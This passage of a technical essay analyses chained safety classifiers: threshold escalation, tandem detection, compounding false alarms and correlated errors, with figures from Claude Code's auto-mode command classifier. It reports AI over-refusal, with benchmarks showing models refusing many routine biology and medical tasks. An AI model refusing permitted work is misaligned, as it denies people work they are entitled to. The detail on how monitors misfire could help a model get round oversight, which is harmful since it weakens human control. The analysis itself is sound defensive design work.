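| 3.09 | None | 10 | 41.8 | 4,110 |
| 2.34 | Half the right amount | 96 | 67.1 | 2,040 |
| 1.59 | The right amount | 559 | 82.9 | 1,170 |
| 0.84 | One and a half times | 2,004 | 88.6 | 2,120 |
| 0.09 | Twice | 4,641 | 89.8 | 4,650 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.59 to 0.09 catches about 7 more threats and adds about 4,080 false positives. That is roughly 585 false positives per additional catch, though a catch justifies only 85. The ratio is much worse at the bottom of that range, where flagged items that score exactly 0.09 include about 7,600 harmless ones for every threat.

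Lowering the threshold to 0.09 after an alarm does more harm than good. A service that did this and used 3.09 otherwise would have a total cost of about 6,100 a day, compared with 5,560 if it never escalated. It would detect 94% of threats, so anyone who looked only at missed threats would think it the best policy so far.

The formula gives a threshold of 0.09 for an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90, or 8,100, so a system would arrive at that threshold by counting one alarm twice. This could easily happen if a developer fed the upstream result into the downstream classifier as an input and a colleague then added a rule that lowered the threshold after an upstream alarm, though either step would be reasonable alone.

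Moderate errors do less harm. Moving the threshold half as far as it should go still captures 70% of the possible saving, and moving it 50% too far captures 67%. An operator can benefit from escalation without a precise likelihood ratio, as long as the estimate isn't far too high.

People who respond to automatic warnings usually move their thresholds too little. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked volunteers to judge whether random-dot images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from a program that was right 93% of the time. They fitted a model to the combined results of three experiments and estimated that the best thresholds were 1.19 standard deviations either side of neutral, depending on the advice. The participants moved theirs by only 0.54 one way and 0.60 the other, about half as far as they should have.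 In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found that people fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable or the task was most difficult, the conditions that call for the largest moves.

In experiments by Botzer and colleagues, participants who set the threshold of a quality-control alarm came closest to the best setting when they knew how probable a fault was with and without an alarm. Knowing the alarm's detection rate and false positive rate, the figures usually used to describe a classifier, helped less. These results matter for automated systems mainly when a person chooses the threshold. An engineer choosing an escalated threshold would probably do better to start from "one flagged item in 112 is a threat" than from "a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate".

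### Later items from the same source

The likelihood ratio of 90 applies to the item that set off the alarm. The alarm is usually weaker evidence that later items from the same user are threats.

Suppose a user who has sent a real threat has a 10% chance of sending another as their next item. The flagged item has only a 0.9% chance of being a real threat. The next item's chance of being a threat is therefore about 0.9% × 10%, plus the base rate of 0.01%, or roughly 0.1%, which is ten times the base rate. The threshold for the next item should fall by ln(10) ÷ 3, or 0.77, to about 2.32, which raises its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%.

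If the chance of a repeat were one in 100, the alarm would less than double the odds that the next item is a threat, and the threshold should fall by 0.21. The full move of 1.50 would be right only if people who sent one threat sent only threats afterwards. A system that applied the threshold for flagged items to everything the user sent later would typically lower the threshold too far, producing a false positive rate of 5.6% on items for which 1% or less was justified.

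The calculation also shows why repeat violations are a better trigger than a single alarm. A single alarm is weak evidence mostly because there is a 99% chance that it was false. If a reliable review confirmed that the item was a threat, the next item's chance of being a threat would be 10% instead of 0.1%, which would justify a much larger change in the threshold.

### Detectors in tandem

Engineers studied this problem to build networks of radar and other sensors that could not practically send all their data to one place. In a tandem network, each detector combines its own observation with the decision it received from the detector before it, then passes its decision on. The last detector's decision is the network's final decision.

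Viswanathan, Thomopoulos and Tumuluri, in *Optimal Serial Distributed Decision Fusion*, analyzed such a chain with a fixed limit on false alarms. They showed that with two detectors, the chain does at least as well as a parallel design, in which the detectors report separately to a unit that combines their decisions. As more detectors are added, the parallel design eventually does better.

Swaszek's *On the performance of serial networks in distributed detection* (1993) gives simple expressions for the thresholds when the two possibilities are equally likely and the noise is symmetric. Tarighati and Jaldén (2014), in *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions*, restate the rule for normal curves. If the previous detector has a probability *p* of being wrong, the next one places its threshold this far below the midpoint after a yes, and the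 same distance above it after a no:

*ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d*

This is the same formula as for escalation. A yes from a detector that is wrong with probability *p* in both directions has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. In Swaszek's case, the threshold moves equally far in both directions because a yes and a no are equally strong evidence. In the example service, it moves down 1.50 after an upstream alarm and up 0.76 after no alarm, because an alarm is stronger evidence than no alarm.

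*On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (Akofor, 2026) extends the principle to any network without loops. Each detector should have a separate decision rule for every combination of decisions it might receive. The proof assumes that all detectors observe the same thing and that their errors are independent given the truth. A downstream classifier meets the first condition if it judges the item that set off the alarm, but not if it judges the user's next message. Independence is harder to guarantee in either case, and without it the alarm is weaker evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests.

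### Choosing the upstream threshold

The upstream threshold should also take account of what comes next. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled workplaces such as flight decks and power station control rooms, where a person checks the alarms of an automatic monitor. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that the monitor and the person together can perform much better when the threshold is chosen with the person's workload in mind. In a related model by Robinson and Sorkin from the same year, which Bartlett and McCarley used as one of their benchmarks, the person adopts a lenient threshold after an alarm and a strict one after silence.

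The example service shows the same effect without a human. Suppose the upstream classifier's scores also follow normal curves of equal width. Given its error rates, the means are then 3.61 standard deviations apart. If the classifier worked alone, its best threshold would flag only 0.09% of harmless items and catch 69% of threats. With that threshold upstream and the downstream thresholds adjusted to suit, the pair would produce 77 catches and 426 false positives a day, for a total cost of about 2,350. The example's lower upstream threshold, which flags 1% of harmless items, reduces the total cost to 1,910. The best upstream threshold for the pair flags about 0.6% and reduces the total only slightly further, to 1,870.

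The upstream classifier can be lenient because its false alarms do no harm unless the downstream classifier confirms them. When a person has to check each alarm, however, false alarms take up attention. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe report that Sorkin and Woods found an alarm may improve on an unaided person only if its false alarm rate is fairly low. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, however, student pilots flying a simulated tracking task while an automatic alert monitored nearby aircraft did better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. The best upstream setting evidently depends on how much effort it takes to check an alarm, which is very different for a pilot and a program.

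### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes-or-no alarm discards most of what the upstream classifier measured. Under the same assumption of normal curves, its threshold is 2.33. A score just above that has a likelihood ratio of about 7, while a score of 4 has one of about 2,800. Both produce the same alarm, so the downstream classifier treats both as if the ratio were 90. If it received the scores, it would use a threshold of about 2.46 for the borderline item and 0.45 for the item that scored 4, instead of 1.59 for both.

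The effect is strangest near the upstream threshold. Two items with upstream scores of 2.32 and 2.34 are practically identical, but the downstream threshold will be 3.85 for the first and 1.59 for the second, so a downstream score of 3 would flag only the second.

Passing on the full score removes this jump. With the best combination of the two scores, the example service would catch 91 threats a day with about 387 false positives, instead of 85 with 617. The total cost would fall from 1,910 to about 1,170. The upstream classifier already has the information needed for this improvement. Most of the gain over a fixed threshold, however, comes from the simple alarm.

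A general approximation leads to a similar conclusion. Two independent classifiers whose full scores are combined act like a single classifier with a separation of √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²), which is 4.69 in the example. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to the study by Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, gives a formula by Meyer and Kuchar for when the upstream classifier passes on only a yes or no. The formula subtracts 0.3 × *d*₁ × *d*₂ under the square root, which reduces the separation to 4.33. The exact figure for the example is 4.26, and both are well above the downstream classifier's own separation of 3.

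A system can recover most of the difference without sending the exact score. In simulated tandem networks, Tarighati and Jaldén found that messages with four possible values instead of two improved accuracy considerably. With 16 values, networks of up to 10 or 20 detectors, depending on how noisy the observations were, performed almost as well as detectors that shared everything. For threshold escalation, this suggests using several alarm levels, each with its own likelihood ratio and downstream threshold. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) also finds that a pair of detectors may do better if the one that makes the final decision first sends a one-bit message to the other.

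Human operators have often failed to benefit from graded alarms. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when the program also reported the strength of its evidence, and Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two, though some other experiments have found an advantage. People struggle to combine evidence in the right proportions quickly, but a program can do it with a weighted sum. The blended design that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Claude works this way.

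## How quickly do false positives grow?

In a filter chain, false positives fall with every extra stage. When a single alarm is enough for action, they grow roughly in proportion to the number of checks. When each alarm makes later alarms more likely, they can compound. The same two classifiers can behave in any of these ways, depending on what happens after an alarm.

### When every stage has to agree

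If two classifiers make independent mistakes, the chance that both flag a harmless item is the product of their false positive rates. Their detection rates multiply too. This is why a filter chain in the example service, at the usual threshold of 3.09, has only ten false positives a day but catches 42 of the 100 threats.

Threshold escalation slows the fall in false positives. Suppose the service adds a third and a fourth classifier, each as good as the downstream one and independent of the others. The table shows how many harmless items remain flagged after each stage, for three choices of the threshold that all later stages use.

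| | Threshold 3.09 (usual) | Threshold 1.59 | Threshold 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| After stage 2 | 10 | 559 | 4,641 |
| After stage 3 | 0.01 | 31 | 2,154 |
| After stage 4 | 0.00001 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Threats still flagged after stage 4 (of 100) | 9 | 70 | 89.5 |

The total cannot exceed 9,999, whatever the later thresholds are, because later stages can only confirm or clear what the first stage flagged. Even the threshold of 0.09, which is far too low for this service, removes more than half of the remaining false positives at each step.

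If the downstream classifier scores every item, as in the airport example, the limit applies to the extra false positives. Items that the upstream classifier passed produce about 991 false positives a day at the usual threshold. In the worst case, the system flags every item that set off an upstream alarm, regardless of its downstream score, and produces 991 + 9,999 = 10,990 false positives a day. An operator who knows the upstream false positive rate therefore knows the worst case before choosing the lowered threshold.

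This limit fails when one upstream alarm covers several items. Athey, Sawmya and Shavit (2025), in *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy*, analyze a chain that searches large three-dimensional images for rare objects such as cells. A first classifier examines coarse blocks of the image, and each block it flags sends eight smaller blocks to a second classifier. An empty small block can reach the second classifier because of a false alarm, but also because of a correct alarm about one of its seven neighbors. If *p* is the share of small blocks that contain an object, the chain's false positive rate is

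*(1 − p)⁷ × F₁F₂ + (1 − (1 − p)⁷) × D₁F₂*

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the false positive rates of the two stages and *D*₁ is the first stage's detection rate. Take a first stage that catches 80% of objects and flags 10% of empty blocks, and a second stage that flags 5% of empty blocks. When objects are extremely rare, the chain's false positive rate is close to 0.5%, the simple product. When one small block in ten contains an object, it is 2.3%. An alarm that applies to a whole account has the same effect. If one user of a shared account sends a real threat, a correct alarm exposes every other user's harmless messages to the lower threshold, and the upstream false positive rate does nothing to limit how many there are.

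Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a filter chain in daily use. Claude Code lets Claude write software and run commands for a user. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands that could do damage, instead of the user. In tests on 10,000 real actions, its quick first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reasons through only the flagged actions, and the full chain blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The second stage therefore upheld about one false alarm in 21.

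The extra stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% in a small test set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Both stages read the same text and differ only in their final instruction, so the results don't show that their mistakes are independent. They do illustrate the limit, since the chain would block at most 8.5% of harmless actions even if the second stage upheld every alarm.

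### When any alarm is enough

Some systems act if either classifier raises an alarm. A harmless item is then left alone only if both pass it, so the false positive rates roughly add when they are small. In the example service, this is the worst case above, with 10,990 false positives and 95 catches a day.

*Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) sets out the choice between requiring alarms from both of two identical detectors and acting on an alarm from either. Suppose each detector flags 1% of harmless items and misses 10% of threats. Requiring both alarms gives a false positive rate of 0.01% and misses 19% of threats. Acting on either alarm gives a false positive rate of 1.99% and misses 1% of threats. Each rule lowers one error rate to its square and nearly doubles the other.

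With more checks, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches certainty. If each check of a harmless item has a false positive rate *F*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

*1 − (1 − F)ⁿ*

| False positive rate per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |

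The middle row uses auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%. A long programming task can involve hundreds of checked actions, so most long tasks would have at least one false block. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if every false positive ended the session. Instead, Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. The session stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with only harmless actions would take an average of 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 false blocks.

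According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block. If the 0.4% false positive rate per action applied there, a session with 26 checked actions would have had about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct, so fewer than 10% of its sessions would have contained a false one.

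Waiting for several alarms before acting, as many systems do, can prevent far fewer false positives than it seems to. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why. Suppose a system compares each person with 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having visited a particular place, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the average innocent person matches five of the 1,000, so a system that flags anyone who matches at least 15 will flag about 226 innocent people per million.

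The number of false alerts can then rise abruptly as the system collects more data. If it tracked 2,000 attributes and still required 15 matches, the average innocent person would match ten, and the system would flag about 83,000 innocent people per million, nearly 370 times as many as with half as many attributes.

Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is likely to flag at least one innocent person, which is a severe standard for a program that screens a million people. The more useful result is that closer observation can raise people's risk of a false flag disproportionately. In one example, two neighborhoods are equally innocent, but residents of one have four times as many chance matches, averaging 2 instead of 0.5. With a threshold of three matches, the system flags 32% of people in the heavily observed neighborhood and 1.4% in the other, a ratio of more than 20 to one.

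If old alarms never expire, false alarms accumulate in an account's history. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, a harmless user who sends 100 messages a day triggers three false alarms in an average of 30 days, and one who sends ten a day does so in an average of 300 days. A rule that escalates after three alarms would eventually escalate both users, starting with the heavier one.

### Long chains that copy the first alarm

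In a tandem network, each detector combines its own observation with the decision it receives, so a longer chain should be more accurate as long as those observations can change the decision. If an incoming alarm outweighs anything the next detector could observe, that detector will repeat the alarm and add no information.

Economists have studied the same problem in people who watch what others do, such as investors who follow each other into a bad trade. They call it an information cascade, which differs from the engineers' uses of "cascade". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a simple model that works equally well for classifiers.

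Suppose threats and harmless items are equally common, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each classifier gets a private yes-or-no reading that is right 70% of the time. Each classifier also receives the earlier answers, but not the earlier readings. The first classifier reports its reading. The second gives the same answer if its reading matches, and answers at random if its reading is the opposite, because the evidence is then evenly balanced.

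Suppose the first two classifiers both answer yes. The first must have had a yes reading, and the second probably did. Together these outweigh a single no, so the third classifier should answer yes regardless of its own reading. Its answer therefore adds no information, so the fourth and every later classifier should do the same. If the first two answers disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third classifier.

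When each reading is right with probability *p*, the chance that a long chain settles on the correct answer is

*p(p + 1) ÷ (2(1 − p + p²))*

If each classifier's own reading is right 70% of the time, the chain is right 75% of the time, however long it is. A majority vote among 21 of these classifiers, each voting independently, would be right 97% of the time. A chain can therefore contain enough information to classify almost every item correctly and still misclassify about a quarter of them.

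In the example service, an upstream alarm isn't strong enough to make the downstream classifier copy it. The alarm leaves the odds of a threat at 1 to 111, below the 1 to 85 needed for action, so the decision always depends on the downstream score. But suppose a better upstream classifier flagged only 0.01% of harmless items and still caught 90% of threats. Its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 9,000 and would raise the odds to about 0.9 to 1. If the downstream classifier kept its threshold at 3.09 and reported only yes or no, a no would reduce the odds to about 0.5 to 1, still far above 1 to 85. The service should then act on every upstream alarm without running the downstream classifier on flagged items.

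Moving the threshold to about 0.05, the value given by the formula for the optimal shift, would make the downstream classifier useful again. It would then clear 52% of the false alarms and wrongly clear only about one flagged threat in 600. This works because scores on a normal curve have no lower limit, so some are low enough to outweigh any alarm. A classifier whose lowest possible score means "probably harmless" may be unable to clear a strong alarm at any threshold.

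Unlimited scores prevent complete copying, but long chains still improve slowly. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win proved in 2008 that a tandem's error falls more slowly than exponentially as the chain grows, even if every detector uses the best possible threshold. When independent detectors report in parallel to a single decision-maker, the error typically falls exponentially. Zhang and colleagues, who summarize both results, also give a limit for the tandem: with *N* detectors, the error is at least of the order of

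*e^(−cNᵈ)*

for some positive constant *c* and any *d* between ½ and 1. In practical terms, using four times as many parallel detectors multiplies the number of zeros after the decimal point in the error rate by about four. In a long tandem, the same increase can do little more than double it.

Letting every classifier see all the earlier answers doesn't help much. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, proved that learning from answers is always slower than learning from the observations behind them. With scores on normal curves, as in the example service, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the truth eventually grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the chain's length. At that rate, a chain of ten classifiers would have to grow to about 10,000 to double the logarithm of the odds, compared with 20 if the classifiers passed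 on their scores. They also showed that the chance of a mistake falls no faster than about 1 ÷ *t*, where *t* is a classifier's position in the chain.

Learning slows because, once several classifiers have output yes, the next one outputs no only if its score is extreme. Another yes is then almost certain whether or not the item is a threat, so it provides almost no evidence. Threshold escalation has the same effect on a smaller scale. In the example service, a downstream alarm has a likelihood ratio of 464 at the usual threshold, 16 at a threshold of 1.59, and only about 2 at 0.09. Before treating four consecutive alarms on one item as four pieces of evidence, an analyst needs to know how far each classifier had lowered its threshold.

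Most safeguards have only two or three stages, so theorems about very long chains are of little use for predicting a safeguard's overall accuracy. The simple model is more relevant because copying can begin at the third stage. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that making one more independent reading public can be enough to break such a run of agreement. They also note that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the senior judges' influence on the rest. A system can do something similar by having one classifier judge the item before it receives the upstream answer.

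### When an alarm affects later items

If an alarm lowers the threshold for later items, each false alarm can cause others. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. For false alarms, the equivalent is the average number of further false alarms that one false alarm causes:

*R = checks made at the lowered threshold × added false positive rate*

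The added rate is the false positive rate at the lowered threshold minus the rate at the usual threshold. It leaves out the false alarms that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a false alarm lowers the threshold for the next 50 items from the same source, which raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. Then *R* is 50 × 1%, or 0.5. On average, one false alarm causes half of another, which causes a quarter of another, and so on. The total is

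*1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)*

With *R* = 0.5, each original false alarm leads to two in total, including itself. A service that screens a million harmless items a day and would otherwise have 1,000 false alarms will therefore have 2,000. A direct count gives the same answer. If each of the 2,000 alarms puts 50 more items under the lower threshold, those 100,000 items produce 1,100 false alarms, and the other 900,000 produce 900.

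The total rises steeply as *R* approaches 1. In the next table, only the number of items each alarm affects changes. If another alarm arrives during an escalated state, the system adds the new period to the end of the current one.

| Items affected by each alarm | R | False alarms a day | Share of items checked at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1,333 | 3% |
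| 50 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 75 | 0.75 | 4,000 | 30% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 11,000 | 100% |

When *R* is 1 or more, each false alarm causes at least one more on average, and false alarms increase until they reach a limit. In this example, growth stops when every item faces the lower threshold. The service then has 11,000 false alarms a day, or 1.1% of its harmless items. It reaches that limit at 91 items per alarm, slightly before *R* equals 1, because ordinary false alarms also extend the escalated state.

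A chain started by a single false alarm may still die out when *R* is above 1. If the number of further alarms each alarm triggers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, about 42% of false alarms start chains that die out, and the rest start chains that keep growing. An operator who follows a few alarms and sees their chains die out could easily conclude that the system is stable.

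Larger threshold changes allow far fewer checks before *R* reaches 1. With the example service's downstream classifier, these are the limits for several lowered thresholds:

| Lowered threshold | False positive rate | Checks per alarm at which R reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.88 | 0.2% | About 1,000 |
| 2.32 | 1.0% | About 110 |
| 1.59 | 5.6% | About 18 |
| 0.09 | 46% | About 2 |

The threshold of 1.59 is right for an item that the upstream classifier has just flagged. If the service also used it for the user's next 20 items, harmless users' false alarms would keep causing more false alarms.

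Escalation often lasts for a fixed time, so users who send more messages have higher reproduction numbers. Suppose an alarm lowers the threshold to 2.32 for 24 hours. A user who sends 50 messages a day has an *R* of about 0.46, while one who sends 200 has an *R* of about 1.8. The average across all users could be well below 1 while the busiest accounts are stuck in the escalated state. *R* can also rise above 1 without any change to a service's settings if people start to use the service more.

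When each alarm lowers the threshold further, testing only the first step can wrongly suggest that false alarms die out. Suppose every alarm lowers the threshold by 0.77 for the next 50 items. The first step, from 3.09 to 2.32, adds about 0.5 false alarms. The second step, from 2.32 to 1.55, raises the false positive rate from 1% to 6% and adds about 2.5 false alarms, so a second alarm can start a chain that grows.

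The reproduction number matters even more when one account's alarm lowers the threshold for others, because a growing chain can then spread beyond the account where it began. Some real systems spread the consequences of an alarm, as when a provider suspends a whole organization. Correct alarms also add to the problem, because the harmless items that follow a real threat from a shared account can set off further false alarms.

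### Waiting for a clean record

Many systems return an account to normal only after a period without alarms. Suppose the account needs *m* clean checks in a row, and any alarm resets the count to zero. If *a* is the false positive rate in the escalated state, the average wait for a harmless account is

*((1 − a)^(−m) − 1) ÷ a checks*

The formula for the wait multiplies the average number of false alarms before a clean run is complete by the average number of checks per alarm. Each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability *s* = (1 − *a*)^*m*, since all *m* checks must avoid a false alarm. The number of failed attempts follows a geometric distribution, as an appendix to *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves, and its average is (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. Each failed attempt ends in one false alarm, and false alarms come once every 1 ÷ *a* checks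 on average. Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, derives the same average wait in another way.

For a run of 1,000 clean checks, the results are:

| False positive rate in the escalated state | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average wait | Time at 100 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,700 checks | 17 days |
| 0.5% | 1 in 150 | 30,000 checks | 10 months |
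| 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 2.3 million checks | 63 years |

An account with no false alarms would finish in ten days. At a false positive rate of 1%, an innocent account would average about 23,000 false alarms before finishing.

Such an account would spend nearly all its time in the escalated state. Suppose the usual false positive rate is 0.1% and one alarm is enough for escalation. A harmless account then stays in the normal state for 1,000 checks on average before each escalation. If the rate rises to 0.5% after an alarm, the account will be escalated for 97% of its checks in the long run, and if it rises to 1%, for 99.96%. Even if escalation didn't change the false positive rate, the account would spend 63% of its checks escalated, waiting for a clean record.

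Few accounts escape early through luck. By Mane's variance formula, the standard deviation of the longest wait in the table is almost as large as its average, which is typical of waiting for a rare event that could happen at any time. About one account in ten would escape within 240,000 checks, which would take more than six years at 100 checks a day.

The wait depends mostly on *m* × *a*, the average number of false alarms in *m* checks. When this number is well below 1, the wait is only slightly longer than the required run. At 1, the wait is about 1.7 times as long as the required run, and at 10 it is more than 2,000 times as long. At a false positive rate of 1%, requiring 100 clean checks instead of 1,000 reduces the average wait from 2.3 million checks to 173.

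For the same reason, an average false positive rate can hide very unequal treatment. Suppose most users have a rate of 0.5% in the escalated state, but a chemistry teacher's ordinary questions set off alarms twice as often. With a required run of 1,000 clean checks, the teacher waits nearly 80 times as long on average. All these figures assume that false alarms occur at random. If they come in bursts, perhaps because a user asks several questions about one sensitive subject, the gaps between bursts are longer and a clean run is easier to complete than the formula predicts.

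A clock that resets at each alarm differs from the system behind the reproduction number, *R*, in which every alarm adds a full period of extra checks. Suppose an account needs 1,000 clean checks to leave the escalated state and has a second false alarm after 100. Resetting the clock moves the earliest possible end from check 1,000 to check 1,100, while adding a full period moves it to check 2,000. If escalation raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, adding 1,000 checks per alarm gives an *R* of 1, and the escalated state may never end. With a resetting clock, it lasts about 3,200 checks on average.

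A resetting clock on one account therefore can't make false alarms multiply without limit. The account's false positive rate never exceeds *a*, and no other account is affected. There is also no sudden change at *R* = 1, because the wait is always finite and gets longer as *m* × *a* grows. But a wait of 63 years is effectively permanent for the user, and a dashboard that tracks only whether the number of false alarms is rising wouldn't reveal it. To find these accounts, an operator has to measure how long accounts stay escalated, and to fix the problem, the operator has to change the expiry rules.

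The same formula can show when a run of alarms is unlikely to be chance. Auto mode stops after three blocks in a row. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, an innocent session would reach that limit about once in 16 million checked actions. But Claude's next attempt after a false block may look much like the first, so three false blocks in a row are probably far more common.

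## What if the classifiers make the same mistakes?

The calculations so far mostly assume that an upstream false alarm doesn't make a downstream one more likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence, because it has to hold separately among harmless items and among threats. Across all items, two useful classifiers will always tend to flag the same ones, since both respond to threats. The assumption fails when they also tend to flag the same harmless items.

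In practice, the classifiers' errors are usually correlated. Developers often train both classifiers on the same examples, or to the same written definition of what to block. Both may receive the same text, so neither can use a fact the text leaves out. Some harmless items also share most of their features with real threats. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A question about that research could set off every toxin classifier in a chain.

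### Look-alikes

Suppose 5,000 of a million harmless items are look-alikes of this kind. Two classifiers form a filter chain, and each flags 80% of the look-alikes and 0.1% of everything else.

| Harmless items | Number | Flagged by the first classifier | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| All others | 995,000 | 995 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,995 | 3,201 |

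Each classifier has a false positive rate of about 0.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 25 harmless items flagged by both. The true number is about 3,200, and all but one are look-alikes. If a third classifier of the same kind were added, all three would still flag 2,560 harmless items, although multiplying the rates gives an estimate of zero.

In this example, the two classifiers' mistakes are independent within each group. They are linked overall because the first alarm shows which group an item probably belongs to. Four in five of the first classifier's false alarms are look-alikes, so the second classifier upholds 64% of the first classifier's false alarms instead of 0.5%.

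Now suppose there are also 100 threats, and each classifier independently catches 80% of them, so that both flag 64. If false alarms were independent too, 72% of the items that both flag would be threats, instead of the actual 2%. The first alarm has a likelihood ratio of 160, but the second, given the first, has a ratio of only 80% ÷ 64%, or 1.25.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the false positive rates are *F*₁ and *F*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two classifiers' mistakes on harmless items, the share of harmless items that both flag is

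*F₁F₂ + ρ × √(F₁(1 − F₁)) × √(F₂(1 − F₂))*

The first term is the overlap predicted by multiplying the two false positive rates, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. In the look-alike example, *ρ* is 0.64. Much weaker correlations would also matter, because the first term is small when false positives are rare. A correlation of 0.01 would triple the number of shared false positives from 25 to 75, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise it to about 520. The overlap cannot exceed the lower of the two false positive rates, which here means 4,995 items.

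Engineers sometimes try to allow for dependence by assuming a pessimistic failure rate for each part of a system and multiplying those rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe this as an informal approach that relies on hope. In the look-alike example, an engineer would have to assume a false positive rate of 5.7% for each classifier, 11 times the real rate, to get the right answer.

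Airport security has the same problem, since two scanners may react to the same harmless object. In *Addressing the dependency problem in access security system architecture design* (1996), John Kobza and Sheldon Jacobson defined a measure of dependence between two devices and worked out how it affects false alarms and missed threats. They found no earlier results on the problem. In a companion paper, *Probability-Models for Access Security System Architectures* (1997), they modeled systems in which different objects take different paths through the devices. Some of these systems outperformed a single device on some measures of error at particular threat levels.

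Some kinds of dependence are desirable. If guards act only when both devices raise an alarm, the best pair misses the same threats but raises false alarms on different harmless bags. Two devices that each catch 90% of weapons will together catch 81% if their misses are independent, but 90% if they miss the same weapons. If guards act on either alarm, shared false alarms are better because fewer harmless items are flagged in total. In the look-alike example, the devices would flag about 6,800 harmless items, compared with nearly 10,000 if their mistakes were independent.

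### Who gets flagged

A harmless look-alike has a 64% chance of setting off both classifiers, while any other harmless item has a one-in-a-million chance. The average false positive rate of 0.5% is far from both figures. If a tenth of a biologist's messages are look-alikes, each classifier will flag about 8% of the biologist's messages. A rule that escalates after three alarms from one classifier would then escalate the biologist after an average of 37 messages, compared with 3,000 for a user who sends no look-alikes.

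Biologists meet far more refusals than other users. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that only an attached data file revealed to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could reason about the task.

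Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. On these tasks, a refusal was therefore slight evidence that the work was legitimate, and lowering a threshold because of it would have been a mistake. Ordinary traffic is different, because Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and wrote the hazardous ones without it, though a capable attacker would also avoid such vocabulary.

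Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams soon after its June 2026 release. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. Basic science made up 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused and 45% of those it answered. Fable 5 also refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases, while the other models refused none.

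Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. An August 2026 update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though the system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. If two classifiers in a chain have the same margin, the second will uphold the first one's alarms about these requests, because both are working as intended.

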